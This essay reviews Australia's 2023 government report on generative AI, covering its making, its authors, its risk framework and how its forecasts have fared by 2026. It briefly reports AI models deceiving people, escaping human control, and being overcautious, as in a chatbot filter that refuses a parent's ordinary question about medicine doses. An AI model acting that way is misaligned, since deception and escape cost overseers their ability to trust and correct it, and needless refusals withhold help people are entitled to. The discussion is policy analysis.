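# Australia's 2023 Rapid Response Information Report on generative AI

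## What is the report, and how was it made?

*Generative AI: Language models and multimodal foundation models* is a short report on the opportunities and risks of systems like ChatGPT. A group of academics wrote it for the Australian government in about a month, in February and March 2023. Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, requested it, and the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which advises the prime minister and other ministers on science and technology, commissioned it. The office of Australia's Chief Scientist published it on 1 June 2023. It belongs to a series called Rapid Response Information Reports, which present evidence and expert opinion in summary form. Reports in the series normally don't make recommendations, and this one contains none.

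The American company OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users after five days. Officials in Canberra had little experience to draw on. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023) is a set of internal briefing notes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), the earliest dated 13 February, the month the report was commissioned. At that point the department had never used ChatGPT, had no security review of it, and had received no guidance on it from the national cyber security centre. The department's main experience of AI was a trial chatbot that answered staff questions about their workplace agreement. A later brief, written for parliamentary budget hearings in May, included a prepared answer that no single government agency led on AI policy.

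InnovationAus' *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan*, a news story from March 2023, added that federal AI initiatives had slowed over the previous two years, just as generative AI was taking off. On 30 January, van Leeuwen (2023), in *Chief scientist warns government to get on top of ChatGPT quickly*, reported that Cathy Foley, then the Chief Scientist, thought the government might have to step up its policymaking quickly. Foley was speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos and, according to a summary by Public Spectrum, a public-sector news site, expected the government to ask her office for a report on AI.

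### The two questions

Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023) wrote *Generative AI* to answer two questions. The first was what opportunities and risks would come from applying large language models and multimodal foundation models over the next two, five and ten years. The second was a request for examples of what other advanced economies had done about AI since the launch of models like ChatGPT.

Neither question covers what Australia should do. Husic described the job more broadly when he first spoke about it in public, in *Q&A at the Science Meets Parliament National Press Club address*. A journalist had asked what the government was doing about harmful uses of AI. Husic replied that he had "quietly, about a month ago" asked the council to look at how the technology had reached this point, how it would evolve, what it implied and "how Governments should respond". The published questions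 largely match the earlier items on that list, but narrow the last to a survey of other countries' policies. Readers could draw options from that survey, but it doesn't commit anyone to adopting them.

The first question is also awkwardly worded. In full, it refers to "multimodal foundation models (MFMs) learning technologies", where the models themselves are the learning technologies, in the sense that they learn from data. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, paraphrases this as applying the models "in learning technologies", which wrongly makes the report sound like a study of educational software.

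### What the terms mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a prompt, a request that the user usually types in ordinary language. The report gives the example of a contract, which older AI could analyse and generative AI can draft. An older system might pick out a firm's contracts that lack a termination clause, for instance, and a generative system would write the missing clause.

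The distinction was less familiar in early 2023 than it is now. The PM&C notes from February defined AI loosely as a system's ability to interpret external data correctly, learn from it and use what it learns to reach particular goals. They suggested that the department might use AI to categorise and sort data. That covers the analysing in the contract example but has little to do with the drafting, although the notes also described ChatGPT.

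A large language model (LLM) is the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numerical settings until it becomes good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. To answer a prompt, the model predicts a plausible next word, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text until the reply is complete. The same system can write a poem, a letter or a piece of code because each is a sequence to continue. It can also produce fluent falsehoods, because the words likely to come next in that kind of text are often true but need not be.

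Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers usually train the model further. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT on a family of models called GPT-3.5 and refined it with supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a scoring system based on people's preferences rewards the better ones.

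The report uses the term "multimodal foundation model" (MFM) for a large general-purpose model that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and speech. For example, a multimodal model can take a photograph of a damaged car along with a typed question about the repair. It is called a "foundation" model because developers train it at great expense on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks, whereas previously they often built a separate system for each task.

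Together, the two terms set the report's scope, which includes chatbots as well as systems that work with pictures and sound. A bank's credit-scoring model or a system that flags suspicious tax returns falls outside the report's questions, however much harm it might do, because it scores or classifies rather than generates content.

### Who wrote it

The NSTC gave the job of writing the report to the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), the joint body of the country's learned academies. ACOLA brought in the Academy of the Humanities, the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, and the Academy of Science. Four professors led the writing. Bell, Thomas and colleagues record in *Generative AI* that 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers also took part, as did project managers at ACOLA and each of the three academies.

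Genevieve Bell, of the Australian National University, is a cultural anthropologist and technologist. Jean Burgess, of Queensland University of Technology, studies digital media. Julian Thomas, of RMIT University in Melbourne, works on media and communications. Shazia Sadiq, of the University of Queensland, is a computer scientist specialising in data management. Having only one computer scientist among the four would be odd for a technical assessment of language models, but it suits a question about the consequences of applying them.

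The wider group of contributors and reviewers was more mixed. It included Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI; Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney; Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales; Rodney Brooks, an Australian-born roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at MIT; and Karen Yeung, who studies law and technology at the University of Birmingham. Brooks has long been sceptical of grand claims for AI, and Walsh has campaigned against autonomous weapons, so the group held different views of the technology.

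The report drew heavily on one research network. Thomas and Burgess both helped to direct the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a publicly funded centre with researchers at several universities. The centre's own announcement, *Generative AI* (Dela Cruz, 2023), names nine of its researchers, including Weatherall and Yeung, among the 31 contributors and reviewers. With a month to do the work, the lead authors would naturally have called on colleagues they knew, and the centre's subject is close to the report's. Still, the group is not a reliable cross-section of Australian opinion on AI.

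Bell was also a member of the council that commissioned the report. LabOnline's *Experts appointed to National Science and Technology Advisory Council* lists Bell among the council's first six scientific experts. *National Science and Technology Council*, an entry in the government's online directory, gives the start of a new three-year term as 28 February 2023, which was within days of Husic's request.

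The overlap seems less strange given how the National Science and Technology Council works. Its current terms of reference, which may differ in detail from those of early 2023, say that at least one expert member sponsors each item of work and that the expert members closely guide and oversee the reports the council commissions. There were also few experts to choose from. Two of the council's six expert seats were empty throughout 2023, according to InnovationAus' *National science council fills vacancies with three new members*, from early 2024. The remaining experts were Bell, the astrophysicist Brian Schmidt, the mathematician Cheryl Praeger and the molecular geneticist Jeremy Brownlie, and Bell was the obvious choice for a report on AI and society.

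A lead author of the report sat on the council that commissioned it, which is a different position from that of a sponsor who oversees a report. ACOLA's statement on the day of release, which the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering published as *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), calls the report independent. That is fair if it means independent of the government, because academics wrote it, other academics reviewed it, and the council's terms require members to attend as individuals and not as advocates for their organisations. But the commissioning body and the authors were not fully separate, which made the seven peer reviewers more important.

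### The rapid response format

The format began during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 Alan Finkel, Foley's predecessor as Chief Scientist, convened the Rapid Research Information Forum, which the Australian Academy of Science ran. The forum took urgent questions about the pandemic, gathered researchers from the relevant disciplines and sent governments a short summary of the best available evidence. The Australian Academy of Science's *Rapid Research Information Forum* lists 13 questions. The first brief, from 19 April 2020, covered whether people could catch the virus twice. Later ones covered vaccines, tracing infections through wastewater, online schooling and people's motives for using the government's contact-tracing app. The forum updated its briefs on vaccines, treatments and antibody tests as the evidence changed.

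Rapid Response Information Reports replaced the forum and covered subjects beyond the pandemic. Australia's Chief Scientist explains that the council introduced them with its refreshed terms of reference, to give ministers a more responsive way to get scientific advice on specific questions. An early one, Australia's Chief Scientist's *Rapid Response Information Report* (2021), opens with a question about which skills the space industry would need and how universities and vocational colleges could supply them, then summarises the answer in bullet points. The generative AI report follows the same design. The Chief Scientist's web page for it uses the old forum's title, "Rapid Research", instead of the series title, "Rapid Response".

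Foley described such briefs more bluntly at Davos, a few weeks before Husic's request, in remarks that Public Spectrum reprinted. When the government asks a question, Foley said, the Chief Scientist finds the best people in the research community to answer it in "1500 words flat". The government can then do what it wants with the information. Foley thought the format was influential because it gave ministers independent, evidence-based advice with no policy attached.

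The report makes no recommendations because of that division of labour. Researchers can establish what a technology does, who might gain or lose from it and what other countries have tried. Whether Australia should legislate depends on values, money and competing priorities, and ministers are accountable for that decision. A brief limited to evidence is also easier to write in a month, since 31 experts who agree about what a language model is may well disagree about how to regulate one. However, readers cannot tell from the report which policies its authors preferred, and people on different sides of an argument can cite it equally fairly.

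Publication did not make the report's contents government policy. Husic announced two papers in the 1 June press release *Safe and responsible AI*. The government's own discussion paper on regulating AI identified possible gaps in the law and proposed options, while the council's report offered "a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward".

### From request to release

Husic said he had asked for the report "about a month ago" in an address on 22 March 2023, the date given in the National Press Club of Australia's *Believing in science and acting on science* (2023). This puts the request in the second half of February, which agrees with the official account. He also said that the work "will be peer reviewed" and that he expected the report shortly. The finished report is dated 24 March, two days later. Husic was answering questions on stage and may have used the future tense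 loosely, and the reviewers could already have been at work, but either way they had very little time.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, ten days before the date on the report, when most of the writing time had passed. GPT-4 was a more capable successor to the models behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI had designed it to accept images as well as text, which made it a prominent new example of a multimodal foundation model.

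The prime minister's council heard the results almost immediately, at its 15th meeting in Canberra on 29 March. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, opened the meeting. According to the summary by the National Science and Technology Council (2023), Bell presented the findings and spoke about business models, the ethics of the technology and the lack of transparency over developers' training data. Members then discussed productivity, future jobs, misinformation and regulation.

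The report is dated 24 March, but the Chief Scientist's office did not release it to the public until 1 June, almost ten weeks later. Dela Cruz announced the release that day for the research centre that two of the lead authors helped to run. Digital Policy Alert states that the council published the report on 24 March, but in March only the government and its advisers had it. Academic listings of Bell and colleagues correctly use 24 March as the date of the document.

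## What did the report say about opportunities and risks?

Bell and colleagues first explain how the technology reaches people, and much of their later discussion of risk depends on that explanation. People who use ChatGPT are using a service that a company has built around a language model. The company's software processes text before it reaches the model and after the model replies. These hidden steps reflect the company's values as well as its engineering.

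Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a six-year-old. The parent sees only the question and the final answer, but the service first combines the question with instructions, which may tell the model to be friendly, avoid certain subjects and take care with medical questions. A filter may check the question for banned content. The model then replies to the question and instructions together. A second filter may check the reply. The service can then show it, add a line about seeing a pharmacist, or replace it with a refusal.

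The company had to decide how cautious its filter should be. If the filter treats every question about doses as dangerous, a parent who asks about one gets a refusal, while a rival service running on the same model might give the dose. So tests of the model alone can miss much of what the public will encounter, and a company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight without retraining the model.

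### Where safeguards fit

The report sets out the life of a model in a table of six stages. Developers can reduce harm at each of them, as these examples illustrate:

| Stage | What the developer does | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trains the model on a vast amount of data | Remove home addresses and other personal details from the data |
| Fine-tuning | Trains it further on selected examples and people's ratings | Reward replies that admit uncertainty |
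| Filtering | Screens requests and replies | Block any reply that contains a private address |
| Testing | Looks for failures before launch | Pay outsiders to try to provoke harmful replies |
| Release | Decides who can use the model, and how | Start with a small group of users |
| Monitoring | Watches how people use it | Let users report bad answers, and act on the reports |

If the developer removes addresses before training, the model can't learn them. A filter leaves the addresses in the model and has to catch each one in the output. But filters are much cheaper to change, because retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars.

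The report also describes a technology stack, the layers an AI service depends on, from chips and data centres through models to applications. Different companies often control different layers, so governments can regulate at several points. For the paracetamol chatbot, a government could require the model's developer to test it, require the company running the service to show warnings, or apply its existing rules on medical products to the app. The choice matters for Australia because most of the chips and models come from overseas, but Australia can easily regulate the hospitals, banks and schools that use them.

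### Opportunities and jobs

Bell and colleagues discuss opportunities in terms of "impact spaces", areas of activity that the models might change, rather than specific products. That was sensible in a month when companies were announcing new products almost weekly.

The report's examples come from health, engineering, law and education. In a hospital, a model might combine a patient's scattered records into a summary for the doctor. An engineer could use one to compare and refine designs. Lawyers could save time drafting and reviewing documents, and a teacher could produce the same exercise at several levels of difficulty. ChatGPT was less than four months old at the time, so hardly anyone had measured the benefit of such uses.

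On the day of the report's release, the minister, Husic, called the upside "massive" and gave different examples from the report's, mentioning new antibiotics and the prevention of online fraud. Fraud prevention relies largely on systems that classify transactions, which are outside the report's subject.

The report presents mixed evidence on jobs. It cites a 2023 estimate by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, that about 19% of American workers have jobs in which at least half the tasks are exposed to language models. A task counts as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. The researchers had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks from written descriptions, and did not time workers doing them.

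Exposure doesn't necessarily lead to job loss. Someone who works 38 hours a week, spread evenly over their tasks, would save nine and a half hours if a model halved the time needed for half of those tasks. The employer could then cut staff, take on more work or let people spend longer on whatever the model does badly. The models may help workers and create new work, as well as displace some existing work. The 19% figure doesn't show which effect will be larger, and it describes the American workforce, whose mix of jobs differs from Australia's.

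### Australia's position

Bell and colleagues judged that Australia was weak in the core work of building large language models and had limited computing power. The two problems are connected because pre-training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and researchers who never do it have trouble learning how. Australia was stronger in computer vision (software that interprets images), robotics and AI governance, strengths that help more with using and supervising the technology than with building a rival to GPT-4.

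The report also gives an example of useful Australian public data: Trove, the National Library of Australia's free online collection, which includes a huge archive of digitised newspapers. A model trained mostly on American and British text will know less about Australian places, institutions and history. An Australian team could fill some of those gaps by fine-tuning an overseas model on a collection like Trove, without building a model from scratch.

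But the team would still need access to that model. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) discussed this problem in August in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*. Burgess and Thomas, two of the report's lead authors, contributed to the submission. It warned that foundation models could concentrate power over knowledge, and that Australian research would suffer if scientists in the countries where companies train the models got preferential access.

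### Three kinds of risk

The report divides risks into technical risks, contextual and social risks, and systemic risks. They differ in where they arise, which affects who could address them.

The report's example of a technical risk is invented references. Academic references have a regular form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal. A language model trained on millions of them can produce one that fits the pattern, with a real researcher's name and a likely title, for an article that nobody wrote. Readers can't tell from the wording that the reference is invented, so they have to look the article up. Developers can reduce the problem by connecting the model to a search engine, but somebody still has to check that the source supports the claim.

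A contextual risk comes from using a system in a setting that doesn't suit it. Bell and colleagues imagine a medical model trained on overseas data that misses illness related to bushfires. A patient comes in breathless after three weeks of smoke. If few patients in the training data had breathed smoke for that long, the model may favour asthma or an infection and fail to account for the smoke. It might have passed every test in the country that produced it, and an Australian hospital would only find the fault by testing it on Australian patients.

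Systemic risks affect whole institutions. The report's example is a flood of generated submissions to parliamentary consultations. One person who uses a chatbot to put a genuine opinion into better English does no harm, and may be taking part for the first time. But someone could generate ten thousand differently worded submissions in an afternoon. The committee's staff would struggle to read them all or to tell how many people they came from, and might start to discount letters from the public in general. The consultation would stop working even if every submission were polite and accurate, so a filter on individual replies would not catch the problem.

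A single failure can also belong to more than one category. An invented reference is a technical fault when the chatbot produces it, a social problem when a student who can't easily check it relies on it, and a systemic problem if so many get into published work that people stop trusting citations.

The report also covers privacy, copyright and First Nations data. Training data can include personal information that people never expected a company to reuse, and users type in confidential details of their own. The copyright questions are whether developers need permission to train on books, articles and pictures, and who, if anyone, owns the output. First Nations communities may have their own rules about who can see or share a story, image or record, and those rules can apply even to material that is legally free to copy. This complicates the use of public collections such as Trove, which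 holds a good deal of material by and about First Nations people.

### The dispute over existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Bell and colleagues mention it only as a public concern that the new models had amplified, and they warn of a polarised debate. They don't assess how this might happen or how likely it is.

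The debate about AI risk was already polarised when the report became public. Two days earlier, executives and researchers had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, asked two Australian academics about the statement. Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne called the comparison "ridiculous". He said pandemics and nuclear war could happen tomorrow, whereas an AI that formed its own goals and decided to destroy humanity was speculation, and talking about it distracted from the harm existing systems did to poor and marginalised people. Simon Goldstein of the Australian Catholic University, who had signed the statement, said the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that nobody regulated AI. He wanted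 governments to monitor models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and deliberate deception.

Good Ancestors Policy, a charity that works on existential risk, was concerned that the government might be disregarding catastrophic and existential risks in pursuit of economic benefit. Its criticism, in *Safe and Responsible AI*, a summary of its submission to the government's consultation, covered both the 2023 discussion paper and the report on generative AI. It wanted the government to acknowledge those risks, fund safety research and set up an Australian laboratory to assess models, while also dealing with current harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms. The charity also supported an open letter to the minister, Husic. According to *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, the Australians for AI Safety press release for that letter, he had dismissed such harms as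 "darkly negative", a criticism of Husic rather than of the report.

McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) wrote *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* for the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group. The submission addressed only the discussion paper, but two of its contributing authors, Kimberlee Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, had also contributed to the report. McCalman and colleagues separated the risk of using AI for a particular purpose from the risk of developing it at all. A system that reads number plates can only cause trouble connected with number plates, so ordinary traffic or privacy law can deal with it. In the most capable general models, they argued, new abilities appear unpredictably as developers use more computing power in training. Some of those abilities may be dangerous, and a test that fails to find one doesn't prove its absence. The danger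 can therefore exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Because rules for hospitals or banks would come too late, they argued that developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do.

This is a good argument for regulating development, but the proposed standard has a problem, because no developer can prove that a large model is safe if no test can rule out a hidden ability. A regulator would have to accept some risk, and the submission mostly left it to future international standards to define how much is acceptable.

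The report's brief is a partial defence against the objection. The first question was about *applying* the models, which leads naturally to Gradient's first kind of risk. Gradient didn't think the models people were using belonged in the second. In a briefing for the 2023 international AI safety summit, Gradient Institute (2023) explained that the models behind ChatGPT were not "frontier AI", its term for the most capable and potentially dangerous models. But the question also covered the next ten years, and nobody expected the models of 2033 to resemble those of early 2023.

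The short deadline excuses some omissions better than others. For the claim that language models could help people make chemical weapons or pandemic agents, McCalman and colleagues cited papers from April and June 2023, after Bell and colleagues had finished. One of these papers, also cited in Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state inquiry, described an exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens. The report couldn't have included that. However, the papers that McCalman and colleagues cited on models deceiving people and escaping human control all dated from 2022, so that work was available, though it was mostly theoretical.

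Documented harms are the strongest argument for the report's emphasis. Australians had recently experienced Robodebt, an illegal government scheme that used a simple algorithm to pursue welfare recipients for debts, many of which they didn't owe. Robodebt didn't involve generative AI, but it showed how much damage even a basic automated system could do.

Two days before the report's release, Seth Lazar, one of its expert contributors, argued with Howard and Narayanan in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, summarised the essay in *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* as arguing that the best protection even against existential risk is a strong research community working on better-understood risks from concrete systems. On that view, a report about invented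 references and badly matched medical data also helps protect against existential risk. Lazar and colleagues still accepted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps raised the probability of a future system going rogue.

All this justifies giving current harms most of the space in a short report, but not really treating catastrophic risk only as a matter of public concern. Even in the rapid response format, Bell and colleagues could have added a paragraph setting out the main arguments and noting that experts disagreed.

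The government later paid more attention to the subject. Good Ancestors Policy, in *Mandatory Guardrails*, welcomed a September 2024 consultation paper that acknowledged catastrophic harm and loss of control over AI. Gradient Institute (2025) doubted that official thinking had changed enough, and told the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that it was applying conventional rules to an unconventional technology. By contrast, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that more urgent harms should still come first, especially when researchers have limited resources.

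In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall (2026) reported the speech in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* and described the new AI Safety Institute, whose head planned to work on both immediate harms and frontier risks. The institute has A$29.4 million over four years for both, which Weatherall doubted was enough.

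## How well has its outlook held up?

The government asked about opportunities and risks over two, five and ten years. Bell and colleagues replied that it was "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade" (quoted in iTnews, *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*). They blamed the speed of innovation, the amount of investment and a lack of technical information. The report contains no scenarios or probabilities, and no separate findings for the three periods. Those periods end in March 2025, March 2028 and March 2033, so only the first can be judged yet.

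The report's caution was honest, because generative AI was so new that a confident forecast for 2033 would have been guesswork, and ministers might have mistaken it for science.

A forecast can be useful without being accurate. Suppose an official has to decide in 2023 how many extra university places in computing to fund. The students will graduate in about 2027, so the official has to guess what the job market will be like then, whether or not anyone offers a forecast. A few scenarios, with a rough judgement of which was most likely, would have helped the official make that guess and shown what might happen if it was wrong.

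Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, had already published a forecast of this kind. Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that Australian industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 AI specialists by 2030. They said the range was wide because nobody knew how far the science would advance or how widely firms would adopt AI. Even the low estimate was nearly five times the 6,600 specialists they counted at the time.

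The difficulty of predicting ten years ahead is also a poor reason to say so little about the next two. Bell and colleagues expected the models to affect "everything from banking and finance to public services", but they didn't say when or by how much, so the prediction can hardly fail. Some of their other statements are specific enough to check.

### Who builds the models, and at what cost

Bell and colleagues said that companies in the United States and China dominated development, which was already clear in 2023 and is still true. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. There is serious work elsewhere, for instance at Mistral in Paris, but it hasn't ended American and Chinese dominance.

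The authors took more of a risk in suggesting that cheap adapted models might upset the industry's business model. Their example was Alpaca, which Stanford University researchers had released on 13 March 2023 and which cost less than US$600 to make. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Alpaca* how they started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned a small Meta model on those examples, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind test by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 comparisons against the OpenAI model and lost 89.

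The $600 covered only the last step of building Alpaca. Meta had paid for the pre-training, and the examples came from a model that OpenAI had spent heavily to build. The test covered only single replies, and the researchers found that Alpaca made things up more often than the OpenAI model, for example getting the capital of Tanzania wrong. No one could sell Alpaca either, because Meta's licence ruled out commercial use and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. The team later took down the public demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

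Alpaca was weak evidence of a threat to OpenAI, but the general idea deserved the attention the report gave it. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies adopting Chinese downloadable models, partly because the models are cheap. Amazon released its own downloadable model in December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Cheap models have put pressure on prices and taken some business, but they haven't displaced the leading companies, which still sell access to better models that customers can't download.

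### The shortage of skilled workers

Bell and colleagues expected Australia to run short of skilled workers within two to five years, between March 2025 and March 2028. The latest annual figures, from October 2026, come just over halfway through that period, and so far the trend is mostly away from a shortage.

Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, lists an occupation as in shortage if employers fill fewer than 67% of its vacancies. Software engineers were on the list every year from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 they came off it in every state and territory (Information Age, 2025). They were among 69 occupations that Jobs and Skills Australia (2026) counted as leaving the list that year, including a cluster in business, finance, engineering and information and communications technology (ICT).

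The 2026 shortage list has six ICT occupations, according to Information Age's *Only six tech jobs now face worker shortages in Australia* (2026). Four are in cybersecurity. The other two are DevOps engineers, who work between the people who write software and the people who run it, and cloud engineers. None of the six is specifically an AI job. Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, left the list in 2025 and returned in 2026, so one year's list is not a reliable guide to the next.

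Hiring has also slowed. Information Age's *Tech job vacancies plunge 15pc in a year* (2026) reported that vacancies fell by 5,000 in a year. Its *Australian tech job ads hit new historic low* (2026) reported that online advertisements for ICT professionals dropped to 5,743 in October 2026, the lowest number since the series began in January 2006. That series understates the number of openings because it leaves out jobs that employers advertise only on their own websites, but it shows a clear decline.

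AI may be part of the reason. The report predicted a shortage of skills, but the technology may have reduced demand for some of the people who have them. The evidence for this is thin. Advertisements for ICT professionals started falling in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026), a note for the Reserve Bank of Australia, found only "some suggestive evidence" that advertisements had slowed a little more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Programmers contributed heavily to the fall in that group, but so did general clerks, call centre workers and receptionists.

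The prediction looks better for AI specialists, a much smaller group. In September 2026 scientific organisations told a parliamentary inquiry that Australia still had trouble attracting and keeping them. Information Age's *Australia 'cannot meet' tech demand without skilled migration* (2026) quoted Kathy Nicholson, manager of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, who said that a specialist's visa took about 18 months and that many accepted other offers while they waited. Witnesses also blamed low salaries and weak research funding. These organisations have an interest in faster visas and bigger research budgets, but their account is compatible with the official figures, because a country can have plenty of programmers and still have very few people who can train a large model.

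On the evidence so far, then, the report was wrong about technology workers in general and probably right about specialists in AI research.

### "Not intelligent"

The report states that the models "are not intelligent". Whether that was true depends on what "intelligent" means. If it means having a mind, or understanding things as a person does, the models' achievements can't settle the question. If it means being able to solve hard, unfamiliar problems, the statement no longer holds.

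In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to certain difficult questions. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), relayed the opinion of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to describe as repeating patterns from the training data. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days.

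The models are still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A system that can prove a famous conjecture but misjudge which result matters is hard to describe as either "intelligent" or "not intelligent".

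The phrase was a sensible warning in early 2023 to readers who might take fluent writing as a sign of understanding, but it was a badly misleading guide to what the models would be able to do within four years.

### Laws in other countries

Bell and colleagues also had to survey what other advanced economies were doing about AI. Much of the legislation was unfinished, so the survey included some expectations about how it would turn out.

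The *Rapid Response Information Report* suggested that the European Union's AI Act might leave out general-purpose models. This was a reasonable worry, because the original draft set rules according to what an AI system was for, and a model like GPT-4 has no single purpose. The EU later added separate duties for these models. Developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties were among the first parts of the Act to take effect, in August 2025. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

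The Rapid Response Information Report predicted that Canada would legislate. This probably seemed its safest prediction, because the Canadian government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session.

The report's prediction that the United States would rely on self-regulation was partly right. Congress still hasn't passed a general law on the most advanced models. President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, states have introduced their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Federal officials have also acted without a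 new law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers that episode and fairly describes the government's new approach as de facto licensing, which is far from self-regulation.

As a guide to the law in 2026, the survey is wrong about Europe and Canada and half right about the United States. This is a minor criticism of a report written in March 2023. But the pandemic forum that preceded this series updated its briefs when the evidence changed, and a survey of unfinished laws needs updating at least as often.

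### Two wrong numbers

The main text of the report states that GPT-4 "will be trained on 100 trillion parameters". This misuses the term, because models are trained on data, and parameters are the internal numerical settings that training adjusts. GPT-4 was also already on sale by the date on the report, and the 100 trillion figure was a rumour. A footnote in the same report correctly states that the model's size is unknown.

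The rumour can be traced to August 2021, when Andrew Feldman, whose company Cerebras makes AI chips, told Wired magazine that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and wouldn't be ready for several years. A blogger put the claim in a headline the next month. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the same blogger later apologised for helping to spread the rumour, and recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had denied the figure soon after the original post. The correction got much less attention, and after ChatGPT came out, pictures of a tiny GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 spread across social media. Two of the posts had about five million views between them.

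Altman denied it again in January 2023, two months before the report. According to Futurism, he called the comparison between GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and GPT-4's supposed 100 trillion "complete bullshit". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* described a parody of the picture posted by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. A quick search would have revealed the mistake, but neither the authors nor the seven peer reviewers removed it.

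The footnote's rumour about the size of GPT-4 does little to weaken the argument, because models had been growing quickly and were expensive to train whatever GPT-4's size. The footnote supports the report's complaint about the lack of technical information, since a rumour like this spreads more easily when the company won't publish the real number.

The more important error is the report's claim that 161,000 AI specialists will be needed "globally" by 2030. The number and year match the top of the CSIRO range of 32,000 to 161,000, which Hajkowicz and colleagues calculated for Australian industry alone, using more than four million Australian job advertisements and other data. Their list of quick facts shortened the range to "up to 161,000", which may be why the report omits the lower figure. Toby Walsh, who contributed to the 2023 report, had been one of the CSIRO study's peer reviewers.

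The word "globally" undermines the point the number is meant to support. Worldwide, 161,000 specialists would be about one for every 50,000 people, and Australia could expect to hire its small share from abroad. In Australia alone, they would be about one for every 160 people, which would be a real problem for universities and employers. But leaving out the lower figure makes that problem seem more certain than it was. The original range would have given ministers a better reason to plan for a shortage while showing them more clearly how doubtful it was.

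### The absence of agents

The report treats models as producers of content and doesn't discuss AI agents. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. A chatbot asked to plan a work trip writes an itinerary, while an agent can compare the fares, book the flights and put the meetings in your calendar. Sumner's software project depended on this kind of work, because the system had to change the code, test it and fix what broke.

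Software that acts as well as writes was already a known idea in March 2023. On 23 March, the day before the report's date, OpenAI announced plugins that would let ChatGPT use outside services, including travel sites. The report can't be faulted for missing so late an announcement, but it was commissioned to look ten years ahead, and such software was an obvious possibility to raise.

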